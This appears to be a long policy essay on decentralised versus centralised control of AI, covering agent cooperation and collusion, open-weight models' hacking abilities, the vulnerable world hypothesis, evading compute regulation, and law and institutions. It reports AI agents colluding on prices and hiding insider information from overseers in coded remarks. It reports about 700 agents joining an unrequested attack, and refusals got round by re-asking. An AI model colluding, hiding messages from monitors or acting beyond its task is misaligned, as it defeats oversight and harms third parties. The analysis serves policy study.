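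In GovSim, a 2024 experiment, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource, and most groups failed to preserve it (*Draining the Energy Commons*, 2026). Foresight Institute would expect agents to do better if they could negotiate their own framework. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own rules. Five agents fished a lake for up to twelve rounds, proposed laws as short computer programs and enacted them by majority vote. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group. The fish left after each harvest doubled, up to the lake's limit of 100 units, so the group could safely take 50 a round.

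All the agents avoided starvation in 30 of 40 runs with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake shrank until it could support a catch of only 28 units, enough for exactly four agents. Groups with laws then avoided starvation in 1 of 40 runs, and groups without laws in none.

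The agents understood the problem and often proposed expelling somebody. But across all the versions, they passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals when the ballot named the agent to be expelled. When Rehm put one such law to repeated votes, 8 percent of votes favoured it if the ballot named the agent, and 55 percent if the expulsion would happen later. A reserve of 100 units, more than enough to cover a shortage of 7 a round for twelve rounds, raised survival to 11 runs of 40, and in ten of those all five agents stayed. Self-government seems to work much better when a group has enough resources to keep everyone.

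Rehm's votes also show that an owner can change an agent's principles with little effort. Adding one sentence to the instructions could raise support from 2.5 to 91 percent for a law that removed the voter itself.

### Whether competition removes scruples

Andrew Critch argued in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) that many AI systems could together ruin humanity even if each did its job properly. In his main example, companies hand their management over to AI, trade more and more with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to live, although no one planned it. Competition drives this process, as it does in gradual disempowerment, and it threatens all four proposals because an AI system with scruples that cost money puts its owner at a disadvantage.

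A prisoner's dilemma shows how fast this can happen. In the version used by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, two cooperators get 2 each and two cheats get 1 each, while a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. If a share p of agents cooperate and they meet at random, the average incomes are

cooperator: 2p, cheat: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Cheats always earn 1 more than cooperators. If 90 percent of agents cooperate at first and owners copy each type in proportion to its income, cooperators fall to 41 percent after five rounds and below 2 percent after eight.

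Now suppose that all agents sign a contract under which anyone who cheats a cooperator pays that partner 2. A cooperator then gets 2 and a cheat gets 1, whatever the partner does. Even if only 10 percent cooperate at first, 97 percent do so after eight rounds. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating more profitable than cheating. Whether competition spreads or removes a scruple therefore depends on whether the scruple is profitable.

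Tewolde and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested six language models in four such games. All six cheated when they played once with no further rules. The researchers then tried repeated play, records of past conduct, contracts, and mediators to whom players could delegate their decisions. Contracts and mediators worked best. Under these arrangements, simulated competition that favoured the highest earners made cooperation more common. Training models to be kind would instead have depended on owners wanting kind models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners kept changing, as they would in a large open network.

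The two most effective arrangements need somebody to enforce the contract or run the mediator. A blockchain can do this when it can detect the breach, such as a missed payment, but it can't verify whether advice was honest. And a contract protects only those who sign it. Critch's companies could keep every promise to one another while the public lost everything, so an answer to Critch also has to give outsiders some power over the companies, through law or ownership.

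### Cooperation against everyone else

Agents that cooperate well with one another may do so at the expense of others. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise profit over either a short or a long period. Those given the long period learned to avoid price wars.

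| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Dispersal helped here, since five sellers could not keep prices up. But three sellers charged even more than two, which is worrying in an industry where three companies receive most business spending. When one agent used a larger model than the other, it led on price and the smaller one followed, so this difference did not help. But a language model and a much simpler learning program never settled into lasting collusion, probably because the simpler program could not interpret the language model's signals.

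In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), AI sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Oversight reduced collusion, but supervised sellers could still collude when pressed to act urgently. Overseers may also miss collusion even if they read the messages. The Foresight Institute chapter describes a study in which one AI concealed insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, and another AI decoded it.

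Reputation systems work only if agents remember who cheated, but Cahyono found that the same memory kept colluding pairs together after their reward had ended.

### Copies are not independent checks

Suppose a network uses AI models to screen proposed software for hidden attacks, and each model misses 10 percent of them. If five models err independently, all five miss a given attack once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵). If they are copies that fail on the same attacks, all five miss 10 percent, the same as one model. If every copy would also miss half of the attacks that one copy misses, adding copies cannot bring the miss rate below 5 percent.

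Keeping agents apart does not make them independent either. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had asked for, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports these figures from an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The figures do not show how much of the shared behaviour came from similar training and how much from the agents influencing one another. Either way, the 1,200 agents would have provided far fewer than 1,200 independent judgements.

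Using models from different developers should help prevent collusion, since Cahyono cites evidence that models of the same family more often make the same choice when they cannot communicate. But it does not fully prevent it. When he replaced one colluding agent with a fresh one from a different model and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

But the newcomers always began by rejecting unverified work, and came to accept it only over time. A network could therefore assign each job to a checker that had never dealt with the agent it was checking, and hide the agent's past record from the checker until it had given its verdict.

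## Security: misuse, attack and the case for restricted access

Random checks can help a network catch dishonest agents, but they cannot stop an owner who runs a model in private and wants to do harm. This limitation is the basis of the strongest argument for putting AI under central control. If one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could, giving everyone the means to do so makes one very likely.

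### Easy nukes and the arithmetic of access

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for money.

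His hypothesis is that advancing technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individual acts of destruction and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

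Suppose that N people have the means to cause a catastrophe and that each has a chance p of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| People with the means | Each has a one-in-a-million chance | Each has half that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |

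Halving the number of dangerous people nearly halves the risk when few people have the means, but hardly changes it when ten million do. This is why Bostrom expects little from attempts to make people less destructive.

The chance p depends on whether a person would try and whether the attempt would work. If only one attempt in a thousand worked, ten million people would pose a yearly risk of about 1 percent instead of near-certainty. The case against open models therefore depends on how much they raise the chance of success and how much damage one success does. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result was one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but a single group that made a sufficiently deadly germ could kill billions.

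### A controller strong enough to prevent it

Bostrom argues that a state could stop people who cannot be deterred only by catching them while they were still preparing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because a dangerous discovery might be used within days. They would also need a way to compel any state that refused to join.

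A system like this would be an extreme form of centralised control. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

Small risks also accumulate under centralised control. If a world government had a 1 percent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Suppose that tyranny and catastrophe would be equally bad, and that the government could prevent every catastrophe. With p at one in a million, control would be safer only if more than about 10,000 people could otherwise cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows the true value of either risk, so this calculation cannot settle whether control is safer, but an analysis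 that includes only the risk of catastrophe will always favour control.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as having laboratories order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines that make it. This would create a chokepoint in the supply of dangerous materials while leaving people free to run whatever AI they liked.

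### Mountains, islands and steppes

Vitalik Buterin wants to reduce the danger without creating such a controller. In a 2024 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as human extinction, at 8 or 9 percent. He also took seriously the fear that giving one organisation all the power would create a Big Brother nobody could escape.

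Buterin's programme, called defensive acceleration or d/acc, aims to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, especially those that work without a central authority. He explained the idea with geography in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. Mountains helped Switzerland to stay independent while its cantons kept much of the power. The sea also protects islands but still lets them trade. The open steppes of Eurasia gave their inhabitants little protection from invaders, and Buterin considers them a bad place for free government. He wants technology to make the whole world more like Switzerland or an island.

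The technologies he favours include encryption, software with mathematical proofs of correctness, vaccines, air filters, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. They would protect people from criminals and governments. But mountains also protect whoever rules inside them, and island nations have built navies and conquered other countries. A technology that protects a country from invasion may therefore do nothing for its citizens, so those pursuing the programme have to consider whom each technology would protect.

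Bostrom's similar principle of "differential technological development" calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin's programme relies mostly on the second. Guillaume Verdon, who runs the chip company Extropic, founded a rival movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, which wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible. According to a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, and who benefits from open source and decentralisation. Both movements fear concentrated power, but they differ over whether the order of inventions matters. The easy nukes example supports Buterin here, since a defence that arrives ten years after the weapon may be useless.

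Buterin also sees a difficulty for any plan that relies on many competing powers. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, he told 80,000 Hours, the ratios between them stay constant, but if the growth rate itself rises, a small lead widens. For example, if two AI systems start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each doubling of capability also doubles the percentage rate of growth (dx/dt = x²), the leader reaches 110 by the time the follower reaches 10, turning a 10 percent lead into an elevenfold one. The follower's defensive technology would be unlikely to last long against such a lead.

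### Software, where a repair can protect everyone

Defenders of software have a major advantage because a fix, once written, is very easy to copy and protects everyone who installs it from that flaw. But attackers may need only one unfixed flaw. Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more therefore depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach users.

Attackers can use open-weight AI models to exploit delays in delivering security fixes. In a test at Epoch AI, described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in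 *The Epoch Brief*.

When a fix takes two weeks to reach users, the delay does no harm if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw. If a model lets attackers exploit it in a day, users are exposed for thirteen days. Defenders have to deliver the fix sooner to close this gap. A better model for finding flaws would not help, because they have already found this one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December 2026 to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days.

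Haigh was responding to a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network's research section in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

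The result does not show that attackers now have the advantage everywhere. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But Haigh thinks the network may have been more secure than many real ones. A well-staffed organisation that updates quickly may still be able to defend itself, but a hospital with old machines that nobody can update probably can't. Haigh advises taking such machines offline.

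### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models from February. In longer attacks on simulated networks, it matched a closed model from the previous November, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag of GLM-5.3 at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index. The two estimates use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has started to widen again.

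The lag is longer than the roughly four months Epoch AI finds for AI in general, and it looks larger on the hardest tasks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released. The first three rows below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The last two come from tests by the company Vals, as reported in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

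| Test | Leading closed models | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the Chrome browser's engine that the model turned into full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 (Kimi K3) |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a company network | 28.5 steps | 17 steps (Kimi K3) |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 6 or 7 | 1 (Kimi K3) |
| Objectives achieved in two simulated break-ins | 81% | 73% (DeepSeek) |
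| Objectives achieved in the harder break-in, out of 31 | 27 | 21 (DeepSeek) |

The averages understate the importance of the single complete attack, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. According to Vals's figures, an attempt costs $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's restricted model. The tests included no defenders, who in a real network might notice the first failed attempts.

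Safeguards do little to change this. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack that the two institutes asked for. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got round this by asking again. People can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer cannot withdraw it. AISI therefore calls the release of a model with dangerous hacking skills a persistent and irreversible risk. A town that fears losing access to AI wants this permanence, but nobody can give it to the town without also giving it to criminal gangs.

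### What a few months are worth

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their strongest hacking models to selected users, partly to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave thirteen large American firms access to Claude Mythos Preview. A study summarised by Mediafax compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms without access, and found that the American firms then disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than before, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. When the comparison was with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. Anthropic chose the firms, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws. Still, even the smaller increase suggests that defenders can make use of a head start.

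The value of the lag between closed and open models depends on who gets early access to the closed ones. Suppose that open models are five months behind, and that an organisation needs three months to find and repair the flaws that a new generation of models could exploit. An organisation with early access finishes two months before the open models arrive. One without it can start only when they arrive, so it is exposed for three months. If repairs take eight months, the organisation with early access is exposed for three months and the one without it for eight. A longer lag would delay the exposure of the organisation without early access, but not shorten it.

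Early access can also help outsiders who use the selected firms' software. OpenAI has used its restricted GPT-6 Cyber to study the core of Linux, and any repairs that result will make a small company's servers safer. But nobody at OpenAI or Microsoft is likely to check the settings of a town council's own network. Only one of the thirteen firms was a bank, and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first. Restricted release also means that only a few companies have the most powerful means of attack, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one route to a coup.

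Defenders without access to restricted models can use open ones. Hugging Face did so when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The head of Vals argues that low prices give defenders a strong reason to choose open models, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The article adds that restrictions on closed models may achieve less than their developers hoped.

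Restrictions may slow the spread of hacking skills. American officials allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 could have gained general skills from those answers but not hacking skills. If so, blocking such requests helps preserve the lag. But the allegation is unproven, and Moonshot may simply have cared less about hacking.

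GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If open models lag by the four to seven months that AISI estimates, one with similar hacking skill would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate may not predict how quickly open models will repeat the recent jumps. Organisations that learned of the danger from the Zero Energy test in December may have only a month or two to prepare.

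### Germs, which nobody can patch

Defence looks much harder in biology. A company can send a software fix to a million computers overnight, while people have to develop, test, manufacture and inject a vaccine. Buterin points out that this took less than a year for COVID. But an unchecked infection that doubles every four days grows from one case to 33 million in a hundred days.

AI models' biological capabilities are already worrying. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and diagnosing failed experiments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and notes that users who run it themselves can bypass its safeguards. But an attacker with good advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so the chance of success could remain low. The estimates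 of the lag in hacking cannot be applied to biology, because AISI measured the lag for no other skill.

A head start also helps less against engineered viruses than against software attacks. A model that finds a hole in a program can help the program's owner repair it, but a model that suggests a dangerous virus does not immunise anybody. Buterin proposes building defences that work against many germs. Suppose that each infected person infects three others. Two-thirds of people would have to be immune to stop the spread (1 − 1/3). If clean air in buildings halved transmission, each infected person would infect 1.5 others, and one-third would be enough. Air filters work even if nobody has identified the germ or its maker, and building owners can install them without a central authority.

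Until such defences are common, d/acc's assumption that defence can take fewer resources than attack seems reasonable for well-maintained software and doubtful for engineered diseases. The case for restricting access is therefore stronger in biology. But restrictions on materials could provide some of the protection there, because making a virus, unlike attacking a browser, requires obtaining physical materials.

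### Real threats and lost freedoms

Boaz Barak accepts that the risks are real but still rejects central control. In *All Watched Over* he writes that governments have often used threats, including real ones, to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in America when Senator McCarthy hunted communists, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when it carried out the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Barak thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. He wants safeguards, and evidence about both the risks and how well the safeguards work, but he thinks perfect safety is impossible and that trying to reach it would destroy liberty. He also thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a well-meaning AI.

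Barak's examples do not answer Bostrom's hardest case. Spies and terrorists did great harm, but none could have killed a billion people, so societies were able to learn from their mistakes. If a single failure could be final, nobody would be left to learn from it. Barak's argument is strong against weaker threats, which account for most of the known misuse of AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These attacks would justify restricting open weights only if the attackers had used open models and would have failed without them. Barak expects those who want restrictions to provide evidence, but Bostrom worries that for some technologies it would arrive too late.

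### Seizing or banning a network

Even if these arguments don't rule out a decentralised network, the network itself may be attacked. The same hacking models can search its software for flaws, and if all its members run the same program, one flaw exposes them all. A company can force an update onto every machine it controls, but in a network without an owner, each member has to install it. If a tenth of the validators still running the old version updated each day, more than a third of all validators would still be vulnerable after ten days, and an attacker who controlled them could halt many networks. Developers could shorten this period by giving themselves the power to update every machine, but anyone who took over that power could install a back door just as quickly.

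Governments can also use laws to attack a decentralised network. China had roughly half of the world's Bitcoin mining when it banned the activity in 2021. The network's computing power fell by about half within two months and recovered by the end of the year, largely because miners moved abroad. The owners of AI chips would have fewer places to go. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Two governments acting together could therefore reach most of it, even if many different people owned the machines.

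Scattered machines are harder to seize than a data centre, but governments can punish a few people to frighten the rest. Suppose a household gains $200 a year from a forbidden network and the fine is $10,000. It will leave if it thinks the yearly chance of being caught is above 2 percent. If dispersal cuts that chance to a tenth, the government can raise the fine to $100,000 and get the same effect.

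A government can also prosecute the programmers. In 2022 the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments. Nobody could delete the program from the blockchain, so it kept running, and the American government lifted the sanctions in 2025. By then, a Dutch court had sentenced one of its developers to more than five years in prison. Prosecutions like this can deprive a network of the people who would have repaired and improved it, even if the network keeps running.

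### Hiding a training run

Some governments regulate AI by counting the operations used to train a model. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This approach assumes that large training runs are easy to find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains how methods that let machines communicate less often could weaken the approach.

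A developer could split one training run between several cloud companies. If four providers each handled a quarter of a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, each would see 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. The providers could look for the regular exchanges of data between the parts, but they would have to share information with one another, and the exchanges can be rare. In the INTELLECT-1 run, they came once every 38 minutes. A developer could also vary the timing to hide the pattern.

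Networks without a coordinator pose a different problem, because there may be nobody a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights does not have this effect by itself, because running a large model for many users still takes specialised machines, usually in data centres that officials can find. A network that could also run its models on scattered computers would remove this last point of control. No training network was fully decentralised when they wrote, and the projects of 2026 still relied on a company's servers, storage or approval.

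Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute regulation, think fears about decentralised training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier training run, even one spread over many sites. Governments can monitor those companies' chip purchases, and new data centres and fibre cables are hard to build in secret. Reinforcement learning may change this, since it needs less communication between machines.

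The runs so far support Heim and Pilz. Covenant-72B was trained with about one-twentieth of the compute set by the European threshold, so a regulator interested only in frontier models could have ignored it. But if the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold each year, then in under three years a run of Covenant-72B's size could match a model trained at today's threshold, and thresholds set for today's methods would miss it. Kryś and colleagues still expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt the same methods and have far more machines. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

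For now, the public gets access to dangerous AI capabilities mainly when companies publish model weights. Regulators who want to prevent this have to deal with a few developers, several of them in China. If those developers stopped publishing weights, pooled training would become a more important source of these capabilities.

A government that wanted to reach scattered machines could try to control their chips. Buterin suggested in 2025 that, in an extreme emergency, the world might need to cut its computing power by 90 percent or more for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new permission every week from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies could not single out an opponent, though they could still threaten to switch off everyone at once.

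## Law and public institutions that could keep AI dispersed

Some supporters of dispersed AI want the law to protect it, because a government can do things a decentralised network cannot, such as stopping a chip company from buying the site where the network's members download models, or making a dominant company exchange data with the network. Shadmy and Ligett (2024) argue in *Reimagining Decentralized Ai* that decentralised machine learning needs legal as well as technical changes before it can give people the freedom it promises.

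But a government can also use its powers to control AI. On 16 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule that requires foreign data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Officials want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. If such a rule applied to a permissionless network, the network could hardly comply, because customers can use it without identifying themselves.

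The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions on open models are now a greater danger than the models themselves. However, a government too weak to restrict AI would also be too weak to break up a monopoly. Laws that restrain companies usually give officials more power, so anyone who proposes one should ask what a hostile government could do with it.

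### Competition law and the right to leave

*The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) finds growing concentration at every layer of AI's supply chain and argues that regulation can counter it. Competition authorities can block mergers, such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, and forbid contracts or discounts that shut out rivals. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) covers an American review of partnership agreements in the industry and older chip cases, including one over Intel's discounts.

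The Intel case shows how slow punishing misconduct can be. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for discounts to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from it. Intel appealed, and the dispute over the discounts ended only in 2024, when the EU's highest court rejected the Commission's case. Blocking a merger prevents the harm, so it suits a fast-moving industry better than punishing misconduct years later.

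Laws can also make it easier to leave a supplier. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask, which reduces the advantage a large service gets from staying closed. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching between cloud companies. A similar law could cover people moving their AI agents to another supplier.

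Measures that disperse control over one layer of the AI industry can concentrate it in another. Davidson and colleagues want to discourage AI companies from designing their own chips, so that no company controls too many stages of production. But chips from Google and Amazon are among the main alternatives to Nvidia's, so discouraging them could strengthen Nvidia. Even where competition policy works, it protects customers from companies but does little to protect them from a government.

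### Public computers and public models

Publicly owned AI would reduce people's dependence on companies that may stop publishing their models. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, recommends that governments ensure at least one fully open-source model, with public weights, data and code, stays close to the frontier. It also recommends giving open projects access to public computers, building shared datasets, and funding smaller specialised models alongside the leading one.

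They also rank AI projects on six levels of "publicness", according to who can use each project, what purpose it serves and who controls it. Hugging Face is their example of the second level, a private platform that serves public goals. The weakness of this level is that the owner can sell the platform, as Nvidia's planned purchase shows. OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is on the fifth level because it relies on commercial computers.

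Spain's Alia, which uses public data, models and computers, is on the sixth and highest level. Sieker and colleagues call such systems fully autonomous, but the Spanish supercomputer behind Alia runs on processors from Nvidia. A country that owns all its computers can still depend on a foreign supplier for new ones.

Sharing the cost would make a public frontier model affordable for rich countries. If a new model cost $5 billion a year and ten countries with a combined 500 million people split the cost, it would come to $10 per person a year. The countries would also have to find enough skilled staff and agree on how to govern the project. Canada has taken a step in this direction. Its 2026 strategy supports open-source AI and domestic computing to depend less on a few suppliers, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

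A government that owns the computers can deny its critics access to them, or train the public model to flatter it. Publishing the model's weights lets people keep an earlier version, and publishing the data helps them find out what changed. Funding from several countries would offer more protection, because no single government could stop work on the next version.

### Cooperatives and shareholders

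In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together who may use it and on what terms. This can give them bargaining power they lack individually, since a developer who needs medical records from 100,000 patients loses almost nothing if one of them refuses. The Decentralization Research Center explored this model in a July 2025 report with the Project Liberty Institute.

Suppose the records are worth $10 million to the developer. A cooperative of all the patients could ask for up to $100 each. But if the developer could buy similar records abroad for $2 million, the cooperative could ask for no more than $20 each. Data cooperatives therefore have the most power when their data are hard to replace. They would have little power over the developer of a general language model trained on public text.

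Wider ownership of AI companies would spread the income from AI more directly. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that companies develop AGI under their home government's regulations, while people and governments around the world could buy shares. He compares this with a secret national project like the Manhattan Project and with an international laboratory like CERN. Company law and stock markets already exist, so his proposal would need fewer new institutions than an international laboratory would.

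The right to buy shares helps only people with savings. Dividing a $2 trillion company equally among eight billion people would give each person $250 of stock. That stock would be worth having if AI companies later became hundreds of times more valuable, but most of the world's people own no shares and would miss the gain. A public fund could hold shares for everybody and pay dividends, as Alaska's fund does with its oil wealth, but whoever ran the fund would control the votes attached to its shares.

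Shares may give their owners little power. Anthropic's founders expect to keep control through special shares, and foreign investors would depend on the company's home government to respect their property. Open Global Investment could therefore give many people an interest in AI companies' success but little say in what the companies do.

### Safeguards against a coup

None of these measures would stop a president from ordering the army's machines to obey him personally. Davidson and colleagues want government contracts and the documents that define how AI models should behave to forbid AI from helping with a coup. Under their proposals, no single person would be able to command enough military AI to carry one out. Orders could require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

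One proposal is for armies to buy AI from several suppliers. This protection fails if the suppliers all used one company's AI to build their systems, because that AI could plant the same hidden loyalty in each of them. An army would therefore have to check who owns its suppliers and which AI they used.

Access to the most capable systems would depend on what they could do:

| Capability | Who would have access |
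|---|---|
| Political and strategic planning | The public where this is safe, otherwise a group including auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
| Hacking | At first, only people defending critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Weapons design | Few people, overseen by several government bodies |

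Legislators from all major parties would receive information about each system's abilities and use. This is far from publishing everything, but it would prevent an executive or a president from being the only person with access. Where secrecy was unavoidable, independent auditors would check that officials had not withheld too much.

Auditors would also need access to a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers with that access found a model's hidden goal, while a team that could only question the model did not. Most open-weight models would fail this requirement, since their developers rarely publish the full training data.

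Davidson and colleagues oppose putting all frontier AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government created one anyway, they would want courts and the legislature to oversee the project, and several companies to sell access to its models. Ideally, allied countries would supervise the project too.

They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their access. Some leaders might also attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. These are reasons to expect fewer attempts, though they offer less protection against a leader who already controls the courts and legislature.

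### How the EU and the United States treat open models

The EU's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but not if they release the model under a free licence and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure.

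An open-weight model does not automatically qualify. The Legal 500 warns that models described as open have very different licences, and some restrict how people may use them. A town that slightly retrains an open model does not usually take on its developer's duties. Under European Commission guidelines, it does so only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute.

American policy changed several times in 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. In August, the White House showed leading companies a framework for this testing. It covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models, according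 to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Developers submit models voluntarily, and officials may review open models later if those models become more capable.

This exemption offers little security. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system de facto licensing and notes that the government had still not published the framework in October. Developers of open models cannot easily rely on the exemption if they may not be able to read its terms. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include constitutional protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. When American states licensed films, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt review by a court. Similar rules would make it harder for officials to suppress a model by delaying a decision on it.

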